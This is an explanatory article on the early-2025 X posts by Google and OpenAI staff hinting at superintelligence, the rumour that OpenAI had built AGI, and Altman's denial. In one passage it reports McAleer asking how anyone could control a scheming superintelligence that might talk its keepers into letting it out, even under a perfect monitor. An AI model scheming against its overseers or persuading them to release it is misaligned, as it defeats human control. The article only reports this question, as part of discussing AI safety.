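# The early-2025 posts by AI company staff hinting at superintelligence

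## What was posted, by whom, and what lay behind it

Around New Year 2025, Logan Kilpatrick of Google and Stephen McAleer of OpenAI posted short remarks on X that many readers took as hints that superintelligence was near. Retellings usually name a third author, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee known as roon, but no reliable copy of roon's posts has turned up. Within three weeks, the hints had contributed to a rumour that OpenAI had already built artificial general intelligence (AGI) and was close to superintelligence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 20 January by telling his followers to "chill".

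On social media, a "vaguepost" is a short public post that hints at important knowledge without making a claim anyone could check. The label fits some of these posts better than others, and the posts also vary in how much readers' interpretations differed from what was written.

Part of that gap comes from the vocabulary. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual or economically valuable work. TIME, reporting on Altman's plans that January, noted that no definition is universally accepted and gave the one OpenAI has historically used: a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". VentureBeat (2025) quoted a looser OpenAI definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system could plausibly meet the second definition but not the first, since doing a job takes more than intelligence.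 In December 2024 a technical employee of OpenAI used an even looser standard. According to *Google AI Studio boss says AGI will "look a lot like a product release"* (Windows Central, 2025), the employee argued that the company had already reached AGI because its latest model was "better than most humans at most tasks".

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far more capable than people in nearly all fields. That is much more than AGI requires under any of these definitions, but discussion on X was quickly shifting from AGI to ASI. McKay Wrigley, who founded an AI training platform, wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat: "AGI timelines are out. ASI timelines are in."

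### Reasoning models and the o3 announcement

The excitement came from a new way of improving language models. For several years AI companies had improved them mainly by training bigger ones on more text, but by late 2024 press reports suggested that this was yielding smaller gains, partly because good text was running short. Altman denied that progress was stalling. OpenAI had meanwhile used the new approach to build o1, a reasoning model, which is a language model that learns through reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) to work through a problem at length before it answers. The computing power a model uses while answering, rather than while learning, is called test-time compute.

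The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025) traces the idea of letting models think longer back to game-playing programs. Noam Brown, who later joined OpenAI, had worked on the poker program Libratus and found that such programs made better moves when given more time to calculate. He applied the same principle to language models, which led directly to o1. The idea appeals to people forecasting AI progress because, if longer thinking reliably produces better answers, a company can keep improving its results even when larger training runs disappoint.

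On 20 December 2024, at the last of a series of daily launch events, OpenAI presented o3, the successor to o1. It also gave the model's results on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that are easy for people but had been very hard for language models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported a score of 75.7% within the contest's spending limit and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o had scored 5% in 2024. OpenAI also announced a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems hard enough to take specialists hours.

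Both ARC-AGI scores came from o3 on the same hundred puzzles. In the cheaper run it produced six samples for each puzzle, and in the expensive one 1,024, or about 57 million tokens (word fragments) per puzzle. The additional test-time compute produced more correct answers, but at a much higher price. ARC Prize later estimated that the cheaper run cost $26 a puzzle and the expensive one $4,560, while a person would do the work for about $5.

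ARC Prize called the result a genuine breakthrough but, in the same report, declined to call o3 AGI because it "still fails on some very easy tasks". OpenAI had also trained the system on three quarters of the benchmark's public training puzzles. The o3 later released to customers was a different model. When ARC Prize tested it for *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one, and stayed below 3% on the harder second version of the benchmark. OpenAI said that the released model did not have as much test-time compute as the December system. When staff posted in the fortnight after the December result, hardly anyone outside OpenAI could try the system that had produced the most impressive score in the field.

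### The posts

Kilpatrick posted first, on 30 December 2024, ten days after the o3 event. He had worked at OpenAI earlier, but by then he was a product manager at Google in charge of AI Studio, the company's workbench for outside developers. Google now lists him as product lead for AI Studio and for the interface programmers use to access its Gemini models. Retellings sometimes wrongly count him among OpenAI's researchers and date his post to January. Business Insider's *A top Google product leader thinks a new approach to AI...* (2024) covered the post the next day.

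His post opened, "Straight shot to ASI is looking more and more probable by the month". He added that this was what Ilya had seen, meaning Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. The "straight shot" is the plan of Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever left OpenAI to found, to aim directly at superintelligence without releasing intermediate products.

Unlike most vagueposters, Kilpatrick went on to give his reasons. He had at first thought Sutskever's plan unlikely to work, because selling products gets what he called a flywheel spinning, which can give a company "a real moat", a lasting advantage over a rival that sells nothing. The success of scaling test-time compute made him think the plan might work after all.

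Taken literally, his post means that a business and research strategy was becoming more likely to work. He did not say how likely, and a rising probability can still be small. He also gave no date and did not mention any unreleased system at Google or elsewhere. The evidence he cited was of a kind that o1 and o3 had just shown publicly, so readers could weigh the argument without having to trust his position.

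The rest of what he wrote is calmer. He recalled that four years earlier, the consensus had been that AGI would be a turning point in history. He now thought it would "look a lot like a product release", with many versions and similar offerings from competitors arriving within a short time, and he was glad because he thought this was probably the best outcome for humanity. This fits a little awkwardly with the first half, in which a laboratory skips products on its way to superintelligence. The two halves are compatible if different companies take different routes, but the second does not support the idea of a secret breakthrough.

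Kilpatrick seems to have remained optimistic. In a later Sequoia Capital podcast episode, *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*, he argues that coding already feels like narrow superintelligence, or superhuman ability within a single field. This differs from his 2024 claim and does not explain what he meant by it.

McAleer's post followed on 3 January 2025. He researched the safety of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision, at OpenAI. He wrote, in one sentence, that he rather missed doing AI research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence".

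In this sentence, McAleer directly asserts only a feeling. He takes for granted in the subordinate clause that "we" have since found out how to create superintelligence, and offers no argument or detail. "We" could mean OpenAI or the whole field. "Know how" could mean having a complete method, or being confident that a known method will get there with enough work and computing power, as engineers may know how to build a bridge that nobody has begun. On either reading, he does not claim that superintelligence already existed.

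Readers tended to resolve the first ambiguity themselves. The Decoder took the post to suggest that OpenAI had at least found a clear path to ASI. The Rundown AI (2025), a daily newsletter, misquoted the post by replacing "we" with "[they]", which attributed the knowledge to McAleer's employer and colleagues. Neither publication reports an explanation from McAleer.

McAleer's other posts that month are a better guide to his meaning than the wording of the first. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of AI news, collected several of them in *AI #99* in mid-January. In one, McAleer wrote that controlling superintelligence "is a short-term research agenda". Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in November 2023, asked him to stop trying to enslave the machine god, and McAleer replied that an enslaved god was the only good future. Later he asked what he called an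 honest question, which was how anyone could control a scheming superintelligence when, even under a perfect monitor, it might talk its keepers into letting it out. Thirteen hours later he concluded that nobody knew and said he had set aside time for the question on Monday.

That last remark is partly a joke, as the post of 3 January probably was. Still, someone who describes the control of superintelligence as a short-term problem expects to face it soon, so it is hard to read the earlier post as only a joke. The later posts also indicate that McAleer was not claiming superintelligence already existed, since a safety researcher who believed that would have little reason to discuss its control as a research agenda. *AI #99* makes the same distinction about OpenAI's staff in general. Mowshowitz wrote that they were "not dropping hints that they currently have ASI internally" but were saying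 that they knew how to build it and would soon do so.

The press accounts that quote Kilpatrick and McAleer do not quote roon. The one roon remark that Mowshowitz reprints in *AI #99* dates from 2023 and concerns a different subject, the idea that AI systems turn out to be well behaved "by default", without special effort. No reliable copy of a roon post from December 2024 or January 2025 supports the usual story, so the wording, dates and even the subject of the supposed hints remain unestablished. The evidence for what the posts said therefore comes only from Kilpatrick and McAleer, one of whom did not work at OpenAI.

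### What OpenAI's leaders were saying openly

Two days later, McAleer's chief executive published something similar, which may have drawn more attention to McAleer's sentence. In *Reflections*, an essay on his personal blog marking ChatGPT's second birthday, Altman (2025) wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He believed that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025 and change what companies produce. He also wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", and that he was fairly sure that within a few years everyone would see what OpenAI saw.

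Excited readers cared most about superintelligence, and on that point the essay claimed less than the post. Altman claimed to know how to build AGI and described superintelligence as the next target, while McAleer claimed the know-how for superintelligence itself. Altman also hedged more than his famous sentence suggests. The phrase "as we have traditionally understood it" leaves room for a modest definition of AGI, and near the beginning he says that there is still much the company does not know and that "it's still so early". He argued that the safest way to introduce AI is to release it gradually and learn from what happens, which is close to the opposite of Sutskever's straight-shot plan.

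According to VentureBeat, Altman said in a Bloomberg interview published the same day that AGI would probably arrive "during this president's term", meaning by January 2029. He had given the interview before the o3 announcement, so public excitement over o3 cannot explain the forecast. In *OpenAI #10*, Mowshowitz read the essay and interview together as a plain declaration of intent: AI workers in 2025, AGI not long after, and superintelligence shortly after that. He complained that Altman had said so little about the dangers, with only a short passage on safety in the essay.

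Altman had also written a vaguepost, more cryptic than either of the others. In early January he posted a six-word story: "near the singularity; unclear which side". The singularity is the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and progress becomes unstoppable. According to The Rundown AI, he then said the story might be about the simulation hypothesis, the idea that our world is a computation, or about the difficulty of identifying the exact moment when AI takes off. Neither explanation was about OpenAI's models, but the newsletter still asked whether something big was happening behind closed doors.

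Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, posted a longer and less cryptic thread on 5 January, complaining that "the world isn't grappling enough with the seriousness of AI". He expected AI to upset domestic and international politics, the efficiency of markets and people's emotional dependence on one another, among other things, and he predicted that businesses and whole countries would have to change their strategies. These are all claims about AI's consequences, and a person could believe them on the basis of published results alone.

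Accounts of January 2025 often include Altman's statement that superintelligence might come "in a few thousand days", but he wrote it the previous September, in the essay *The Intelligence Age* (Altman, 2024). *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025), a Fortune article, wrongly attributes the phrase to his January blog post, *Reflections*, where it does not appear. Fortune had reported the correct source at the time. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away* (Morris, 2024) quoted the whole sentence, including the warning that "it may take longer", and calculated that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 is nearly fourteen. Counted from the essay's date, 23 September 2024, that gives a range from early 2030 to mid-2038. Altman made this loose guess three months before OpenAI announced o3, so it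 cannot have been a reaction to anything that happened around New Year.

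## How the hints grew into a rumour that OpenAI had built it

None of the New Year posts claimed that anyone had built superintelligence. By 20 January, enough people on X believed OpenAI had built at least AGI that Altman himself denied it. News writers, a well-known AI commentator, anonymous accounts posing as insiders, and columnists at the news site Axios had all passed the story on. Only the anonymous accounts seem to have made things up. The others mostly rearranged what they had or left out a qualification when they repeated it.

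### Separate posts become one story

Kilpatrick had written about a rival's strategy, McAleer about missing the old days of research, and Altman about his company's plans. News writers grouped these remarks because all three mentioned superintelligence. The site Marketing AI Institute used the heading "A Flood of ASI Signals" and opened with Kilpatrick's post ("It all started when..."). It asked whether the world was really close to superhuman AI.

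The word "signal" implies that the sender knows something, and "it all started" implies that the later remarks followed from Kilpatrick's, but nothing indicates that McAleer or Altman was responding to him. Grouping the remarks also made the three men look like independent witnesses to one event, when all of them had just seen the same o3 results and could have been reacting to those.

When Nolan described the rumour's origin for Fortune on 20 January, she did not mention Kilpatrick's employer and attributed the rumour to "recent teasers posted by OpenAI employees". The word "teasers" suggested that OpenAI had something to reveal.

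### Branwen's explanation

In mid-January Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, tried to explain the mood at OpenAI in a comment on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. His comment appeared under a calm essay called *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*. The essay noted that forecasts on two prediction sites had moved by only about a year after o3, and concluded that AGI might be a year closer than before.

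Branwen thought that much of o1's value lay in producing training data for the next model, and that people were wrong to judge it mainly as a product. When o1 works on a hard problem, many of its attempts fail, but some reach the right answer. OpenAI can take the successful attempts, cut out the dead ends and train o3 on the reasoning that remains, so that o3 goes more directly to answers that o1 found by trial and error. o3 can then solve harder problems, and OpenAI can use those solutions to train the model after it.

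Branwen argued that letting one model think for longer would not achieve the same thing, because the benefit comes quickly and then levels off. A computer can examine more chess positions per second than a grandmaster, but it plays well only if it examines the right ones. A company therefore has to alternate between running long searches to produce better examples and training a better searcher on those examples. His precedent was AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, the Go-playing programs from Google's DeepMind, which ended up superhuman and cheap to run.

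If this is right, a company has reason to keep its strongest models for itself. Branwen was "mildly surprised" that OpenAI had released o1-pro, the most expensive version of o1, when it could have used the computing power to train o3. He added that outsiders might never see the models in between. The theory appealed to people who already suspected a secret breakthrough because it explained why there was no public sign of one.

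Branwen used the same argument to explain why OpenAI's people were "suddenly weirdly, almost euphorically, optimistic on Twitter". The reason, he wrote, might be the improvement from GPT-4o to o3, which he compared to watching AlphaGo's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, keep rising. Staff might feel that the company had "broken out" into recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does better research. On this view, o4 or o5 would be able to automate AI research "and finish off the rest". As evidence he quoted two public statements by Altman, one from November 2024 and one from *Reflections*. Neither described an unreleased model.

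The comment therefore combined a technical argument, which anyone could assess, with a guess about how some people felt. As it spread, the guess became a claim about what OpenAI had done. Branwen had written "There may be a sense that they've 'broken out'". Nolan's article dropped "a sense that" and described a theory that "the company may have" broken out. Thane Ruthenis, a contributor to the AI Alignment Forum, wrote that people on X were similarly repeating the comment as a claim that OpenAI was close to superintelligence, when Branwen had said only that its staff might feel as if they were.

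Branwen later added a correction near the top of the comment, citing the "absurd response" to it. "I do not think OA has achieved AGI", he wrote, and he did not think OpenAI was about to. "I am trying to figure out what they think", he explained. He wrote that o1-style training might be "one weird trick" that raises benchmark scores once, after which progress returns to its usual pace. To think otherwise, he would need to see "real far transfer", meaning that skill gained in fields such as mathematics and programming carried over to very different tasks.

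Other commenters had similarly objected that the cycle works only if something can tell right answers from wrong ones. A game of Go ends in a win or a loss, and a computer can run a short program or check a formal proof. A book summary has no comparable test, so a model could think about one for hours and end up with something worse than its first attempt. Branwen largely agreed, writing in a follow-up that o1's method "doesn't look like a break-out to me", since being very good at coding does not make a model exceptional at booking plane tickets. He added that even in mathematics, a proof checker can establish that a theorem is true but not that it is worth having.

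The staff's confidence still puzzled him. OpenAI might be wrong, or it might know something he did not. Its researchers might also believe that a model good enough at mathematics and code could do the research needed to solve the remaining problems. An early copy of the LessWrong page contains neither the correction nor this follow-up, so anyone who read the comment then saw the case for a breakout without his doubts.

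Ruthenis also asked which OpenAI employees Branwen had meant. In another edit to his comment, Branwen said he meant Altman, roon and Noam Brown, as well as Sutskever, Will Bryk, Miles Brundage, someone he calls only "Apples", and "several others". He also mentioned private communications, which nobody else can check, and what he took to be echoes among people at other laboratories.

This is a loose definition of OpenAI staff, since Sutskever and Brundage had both left the company during 2024 and Bryk ran a different one, Exa. Branwen did not name McAleer, though "several others" could include him. In the edit, he also named three X accounts that he did not mean. Those accounts had been passing themselves off as insiders, so a reader who saw only a reference to euphoric OpenAI people could easily have thought he meant them.

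### The false insiders

After Altman's denial, Ruthenis wrote a long post reconstructing what these accounts had done. Accounts calling themselves "Satoshi" and "Riley Coyote" began to imply that OpenAI had recently finished training a model whose abilities had surprised and scared its own researchers. They also suggested that the model had produced an innovation or was connected with "innovators", the fourth level on OpenAI's scale of progress towards AGI. A third poster, known for using a strawberry emoji, joined in. Ruthenis estimated that this person had been posting similar hints for about a year.

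Until then, the people passing the story along had been interpreting real remarks. These accounts added the claim, absent from those remarks, that a particular model already existed and had frightened the people who made it.

The accounts gave no proof of any connection with OpenAI. According to Ruthenis, they simply started acting as if everyone knew they were associates of the company posting leaks, without ever saying so. The person behind "Satoshi" claimed to be able to post secrets because they had compromising information about senior employees. "Riley Coyote" had a different backstory, which suggested that "Satoshi" was the source, so even by the accounts' own telling, the second leak partly repeated the first.

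Some real news then appeared to support them. OpenAI had developed GPT-4b micro, a specialised model that suggests changes to the proteins used to turn ordinary cells into stem cells. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #100* (2025) that it was meant to help Retro, a longevity company in which Altman had invested $180 million. According to OpenAI, researchers had used the model's suggestions to make two of the proteins more than 50 times as effective on preliminary measures. Mowshowitz called this huge. In a separate comment, Ruthenis called the model "very powerful, very cool" but thought it was almost no progress towards AGI.

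The accounts quickly worked this news into their story, saying that the secret breakthrough resembled GPT-4b micro and had produced something in "health and longevity", but was much broader. As far as Ruthenis could tell, they had added these details only after the news came out. Their earlier prediction had been little more than "innovators are coming", which was vague enough for the biology model to seem to confirm it.

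Over the following days they went further, claiming that superintelligence was now possible in "weeks, not years" and that OpenAI would keep the model, which they called "o4-alpha", from the public until 2026 as part of a long-term plan. Because of this supposed delay, nobody could count the lack of a launch in the next few months as evidence against the story.

### The Axios column

Established journalists then gave readers another reason to think something was happening. On Sunday 19 January, the day before Donald Trump's inauguration, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column (2025) appeared under the headline "Coming soon: Ph.D.-level super-agents". It began by reporting that the architects of leading AI models were "abuzz" because a top company, "possibly OpenAI", would within weeks announce a breakthrough that produced agents able to do complex human tasks.

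The columnists had some reporting to support this. They had learned that Altman would hold a closed-door briefing for US government officials in Washington on 30 January. Sources in government and at leading AI companies had told them that recent advances were exceeding projections and that the coming advance was significant. They also reported that several OpenAI employees had been telling friends they were "jazzed and spooked" by recent progress. The columnists did not name the employees or say what the progress was, and their wording does not make clear whether they had spoken to the employees or only to the friends.

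Much of the column's force came from placing the briefing immediately after the predicted breakthrough. A reader could easily assume that Altman was going to tell the government about the breakthrough, though the columnists never wrote this. They quoted nobody from OpenAI describing a super-agent. To show why the advance mattered, they quoted Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who had said publicly that his company would probably have an AI able to work as a mid-level engineer in 2025. Their examples of what super-agents might do, such as building payment software from scratch or organising an office retreat, were hypothetical.

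The column also warned that "the AI world is full of hype" and that investors have reason to present small advances as epic ones. It said that most people still struggled to get the popular models to do anything close to human work, and that AI's tendency to make things up would be an even bigger problem in agents that acted on their own. It quoted Noam Brown, who had complained two days earlier about vague hype. It did not report that OpenAI had built AGI or superintelligence.

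Mowshowitz did not accept the briefing as evidence of an unknown advance. He wrote that the government ought to be getting a briefing, given the new administration, the new Congress and the coming release of o3. But his summary shows how the super-agent story was changing as it spread. He referred to buzz about OpenAI staff "saying they have" a big breakthrough on such agents. The columnists had said only that the company was possibly OpenAI, and the staff they described had been talking about recent progress in general.

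### Trolls or a campaign

Ruthenis was confident that the claims were false, and offered two explanations for the episode. The people behind the anonymous accounts might be trolls who had started hyping OpenAI the way promoters hype worthless cryptocurrencies. Or OpenAI might have organised the episode as a publicity campaign.

Ruthenis was "slightly inclined" to believe that OpenAI was behind a campaign, mostly because of timing and motive. The hype, the biology news and the Axios column had all come within about three days, and Axios had a partnership with OpenAI. He considered the column misleading and was sure that the company had coordinated it with Axios. He also drew on an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, that false alarms benefit OpenAI because they keep supporters excited and lead sceptics to ignore warnings, so that fewer people would believe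 a real whistleblower later.

None of this connects OpenAI to the anonymous accounts. The partnership does not show that OpenAI shaped the column, which quoted one of the company's researchers playing down the excitement. Ruthenis suggested innocent explanations for the timing, including coincidence and a leak from a newspaper working on the biology story. He also doubted that a company about to replace much of the workforce would bother with such childish methods. Elsewhere, he argued that a campaign of deniable leaks could work only once, because OpenAI would disappoint its allies if the leaks proved false and teach its rivals to believe the next ones if they proved true. Trolls looking for attention would explain the accounts without any of these difficulties, and no proof of a campaign has emerged.

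As part of his case against the supposed insiders, Ruthenis said he could find no OpenAI employee who had joined in the hype under a real name. That holds for the story about a frightening new model, which no identified employee is known to have repeated, but not for the wider excitement. McAleer had posted under his own name on 3 January, well before the mid-January burst, and Altman had contributed his six-word story.

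This also affects the beginning of Ruthenis's timeline, where he presents Branwen's comment as an attempt to explain accounts with unproven links to OpenAI. Branwen's later list shows that he was thinking mostly of known people. Ruthenis had wondered in an aside whether Branwen meant some other group that Ruthenis had missed.

### Why X suited the rumour

Company researchers, their imitators and the journalists who cover them all post on X, where their remarks appear in the same feed and format. OpenAI's posting habits made imitation easier. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, complained in a post quoted in *AI #100* that the company reported its progress mainly through "vague and oracular X posts". Anyone can write a hint with no checkable content, so a stranger's can be as convincing as an employee's.

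Readers knew that at least one OpenAI employee, roon, posted under a pseudonym, so they could not dismiss an account just because its owner was anonymous. Ruthenis suspected that the false insiders were "attention-seeking roon copycats", and thought that roon's own posts were no stranger than usual that month. The roon posts in *AI #100* fit that description. They argue about jobs, education and economic growth, and one says that advanced AI would be less like a billion middling chatbots than "a handful of unimaginably bright minds". None mentions a secret model.

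Outsiders had no easy way to check who worked at OpenAI, and the company had little reason to identify its pseudonymous staff, but it could deny the story. According to Ruthenis, the fake insiders kept escalating after Brown's complaint and quieted down only after Altman's post on 20 January.

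## The denials and the backlash

On Friday 17 January, Noam Brown wrote, "Lots of vague AI hype on social media these days". He said there were good reasons for optimism but that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain". According to Nolan, Brown still believed that o1 "represents a new scaling paradigm", a new way of getting better results from more computing power. Brown also said that OpenAI was early in scaling it up and had not yet achieved superintelligence.

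Enthusiasts could not easily dismiss Brown as a pessimist. His research had led to o1, and Branwen had named him among the people whose euphoria needed explaining. He was still optimistic that week. When Paul Schrader, the screenwriter of *Taxi Driver*, said that an AI had come up with better ideas for Paul Schrader scripts than he had, Brown commented that Schrader was early. In a post that Mowshowitz reprints in *AI #100*, Brown predicted that competitive programmers would have the same experience "within a couple years" and that everyone would eventually have a "Lee Sedol moment", named after the Go champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2016. These ambitious predictions concern the next few years, not a finished system.

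The Decoder presented Brown's post as a direct challenge to recent statements from within OpenAI, citing McAleer's as the example. But Brown named nobody, and he could equally have meant the anonymous accounts. His statement that problems remained unsolved contradicts McAleer only if McAleer was claiming a complete method rather than an approach that still needed work.

### What Altman denied

On Monday 20 January Altman wrote that "twitter hype is out of control again" and that "we are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it". He promised "some very cool stuff" but asked his followers to "chill and cut your expectations 100x".

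As the word "again" suggests, there had been earlier hype. In January 2023, as rumours spread about the coming GPT-4, Altman told an interviewer that people were "begging to be disappointed and they will be". Futurism reported at the time that he also said OpenAI did not have AGI, although "that's sort of what's expected of us".

In the 2025 post, Altman said that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it in February. Since superintelligence would exceed AGI on any usual definition, he was also denying the more extreme rumour. The remark about deployment adds little if there was nothing to deploy, but it answered people who expected a launch within weeks.

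Altman did not withdraw his claim to know how to build AGI or revise his forecast that it would probably arrive by January 2029. He did not mention McAleer. He blamed Twitter for the hype without distinguishing the impostors from his own staff or himself. He also did not say which definition of AGI he was using, although a technical employee had argued in December that OpenAI's latest model already qualified. Altman was either applying a stricter standard than this employee or judging the model less favourably.

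Altman's "100x" cannot be taken literally, but he gave more useful guidance elsewhere that month. In a post that appears in *AI #99*, he predicted that people would first panic because o3 was smarter than they were, then wonder what was for dinner ten minutes later, and ten minutes after that complain that o3 was bad and slow. Mowshowitz wrote that this changed his view of o3. He had worried that the model might be much better than outsiders realised, and Altman seemed to be saying that it was not. Altman also said that o3-mini, the smaller version due out within weeks, would be worse than o1-pro at most things, though much faster.

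### Why it looked like a reversal

Altman's denial is compatible with *Reflections*. In that essay he had written "As we get closer to AGI", which makes little sense if OpenAI already had it. He had also admitted that the company needed "such a crazy amount of capital" and had to build things it had not understood a few years earlier. A company can be confident of its method and still lack the money, computers or time to carry it out. Altman did not back away from the larger claim afterwards, and in a February blog post he still described AGI as "coming into view". *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'* (Barfield, 2025) quoted the phrase the following month.

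Even so, readers understandably thought Altman had changed his mind. In January he had written that OpenAI was beginning to turn its aim beyond AGI, which could imply that it had finished building AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, took him to be claiming that OpenAI was "now on to new and better things". Marcus's reply, *Sam Altman thinks that AGI is basically a solved problem*, had a title that went further than Altman had. As the rumour spread, "we know how to build it" became "we have built it", so Altman seemed to be taking back the first statement when he denied the second.

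It did not help that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written about a "glorious future" two weeks before he told people to chill and said their expectations were a hundred times too high. Some of them had believed impostors, but others had believed Altman and his staff.

### Who had raised the expectations

David Meyer made this complaint the next day in Fortune's AI newsletter. In *'Manipulative and disgraceful'*, Meyer (2025) suggested that if Altman was so opposed to hype, he should also criticize his own six-word story about the singularity. Meyer accepted that it was a story but thought it "also came across as a strong hint".

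Altman deserves some credit for ending the rumour and some blame for the mood in which it spread. The most specific falsehoods came from people with no proven connection to OpenAI, and both he and Brown contradicted the rumour within days after it took off. A company that wanted people to believe it could have kept quiet. But Altman had left his own hint standing for more than two weeks, and even his correction included a teaser about "very cool stuff".

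Altman has continued to face the charge. Platformer published a later column, *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Altman was asking the public to tone down the debate about AI, and the columnist asked who had inflamed it in the first place.

Most of the other published criticism came before the denials and concerned what Altman had openly claimed in his essay, so denying that OpenAI had built AGI did not answer it.

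### The marketing charge

Ed Zitron, a public relations manager and critic of AI companies, told journalists to stop printing everything Altman said "like it's truth". Benjamin Riley, who founded the think tank Cognitive Resonance, compared OpenAI to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting scandal. VentureBeat quoted both remarks the day after the essay appeared. Neither remark includes a reason Altman would exaggerate, but other writing by and about Zitron and Riley does.

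Riley was a summer associate at JP Morgan in 2000, when the bank assigned him to value an Enron venture called The NewPower Company. Futurism quoted more of his comparison, including his description of OpenAI as a "High flying VC darling", and added that investors had valued OpenAI at $157 billion the previous October, although it had never made a profit. The resemblance might justify a closer look at OpenAI's accounts, but it is not evidence of fraud.

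In February, Zitron went further in *The Generative AI Con*, calling large language models "a cynical bubble inflated by OpenAI CEO Sam Altman". He had made similar arguments before the New Year posts. When OpenAI's five-level scale of progress towards AGI leaked, he wrote in *Put Up Or Shut Up* that the leak felt like "a marketing exercise". The false insiders later borrowed the term "innovators" from this scale. In *AI Generated Business*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Merchant (2024) had also treated talk of AGI as marketing for a company in search of revenue.

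OpenAI's staff may have believed what they posted, even though the company needed money and so had a reason to exaggerate. Altman had acknowledged that need in the essay, and in the week of his denial the company and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest a claimed $500 billion in American AI infrastructure. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger of AI very seriously, had argued on 16 January that people at the major laboratories "believe their own hype". He was very confident that they meant what they said about future AI and its risks, though he allowed that they were biased and might well be wrong. McAleer's worries about controlling superintelligence fit sincere belief better than they fit a sales campaign.

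Mowshowitz made an exception for what companies say about their own products, which he treated as empty hype until proven otherwise. Altman's claim to know how to build AGI is hard to classify because it is both a forecast about AI and a boast about OpenAI.

A reader commenting under Marcus's reply made a similar marketing charge, arguing that OpenAI had spent years telling investors that language models would lead to AGI, could not admit to being wrong, and would describe any result optimistically. Altman's remarks about o3 and o3-mini are slight evidence against this, since he was playing down products that OpenAI was about to release.

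### What o1 still got wrong

When an MIT professor asked Marcus how he could be so confident that OpenAI was not very close to AGI, he answered with a list of known technical weaknesses. The main one was distribution shift, in which a model does well on problems like those in its training data but does worse on problems that differ from them, sometimes only slightly. On questions from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, o1's performance fell by 30% after researchers made small changes such as renaming the variables.

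He added that language models still had unreliable common sense and made things up. He suspected that o1's best results came from fields where OpenAI could generate large amounts of extra training data, and that elsewhere it might be little better than GPT-4. Branwen had expressed a similar doubt.

Altman had never claimed that o1 was AGI, so its mistakes do not directly refute him. Marcus's more important point was that nobody had a "principled" solution to any of these problems, some of which he had been describing for decades. It is hard to see how a company could know how to build AGI without solving them. Marcus did not claim to be certain that AGI was far off, and said he would look at new evidence.

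In February, Benjamin Todd replied to a later set of Marcus's tests, in which the free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, had made mistakes. In *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, Todd (2025) gave the same questions to o1, which was available for $20 a month. Asked for a table of American states with their population, area and median income, GPT-4o had left out some states, while o1 listed all 50. It also seemed to manage a column for population density and a count of the vowels in each name. Todd pointed to a pattern in which Marcus published problems that GPT-2 could not solve, GPT-3 solved most of them, Marcus published new problems that GPT-3 could not solve, and GPT-4 solved most of those.

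This is a good reason not to treat a model's current failures as permanent, and it suggests that progress can sometimes come without a principled solution. It does not answer the Putnam result, because Todd tested whether o1 could do simple tasks, not whether it could handle unfamiliar versions of hard ones. He also agreed with Marcus that AI agents were not yet working well.

### Whether the words meant anything

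Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected to the vocabulary. In *Sam Altman's Fever Dream*, an episode of their podcast recorded on 13 January, Bender and Hanna (2025) read through Altman's essay line by line. Bender pointed out that the phrase "As we get closer to AGI" takes for granted that AGI is real and that people are approaching it. Linguists call such assumptions presuppositions. A listener has to accept them to follow the sentence, so they can go unchallenged, and McAleer's post relies on them in the same way.

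Hanna was blunter about "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", saying it "doesn't mean anything". The pair also objected to ARC Prize's account of AGI. ARC Prize rejected the common definition, based on economically valuable work, and defined AGI as the ability to learn new skills efficiently and solve open-ended problems. Hanna complained that ARC Prize did not define a skill or an open-ended problem.

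The criticism is weaker for AGI than for superintelligence. OpenAI had published its own economic definition of AGI, which TIME quoted, and Altman's phrase "as we have traditionally understood it" seems to refer to it. People can disagree about how many jobs a system must be able to do to qualify, but one that could do hardly any would plainly fail. Readers also understood what Altman's denial ruled out, so the term had some meaning. Altman offered no comparable test for superintelligence, so nobody could say exactly what McAleer thought researchers had learned to create.

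### Low trust, and people worried about AI

Altman's denial came in a bad week for OpenAI's credibility. Meyer reported that the company had funded FrontierMath, a test on which o3 had scored about 25% and earlier models less than 2%. Under its contract with OpenAI, Epoch AI, the research group behind the test, could not disclose the funding until the day o3 was announced. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch apologised and said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them.

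The dispute gave people a reason to doubt one of the results behind the excitement, though it did not show that OpenAI had cheated. On the day of Altman's denial, Marcus told Fortune that the presentation of o3 had been "manipulative and disgraceful". In a comment that Mowshowitz reprinted, Ozzie Gooen saw few reasons to trust OpenAI's communications, especially the "tweets from various employees".

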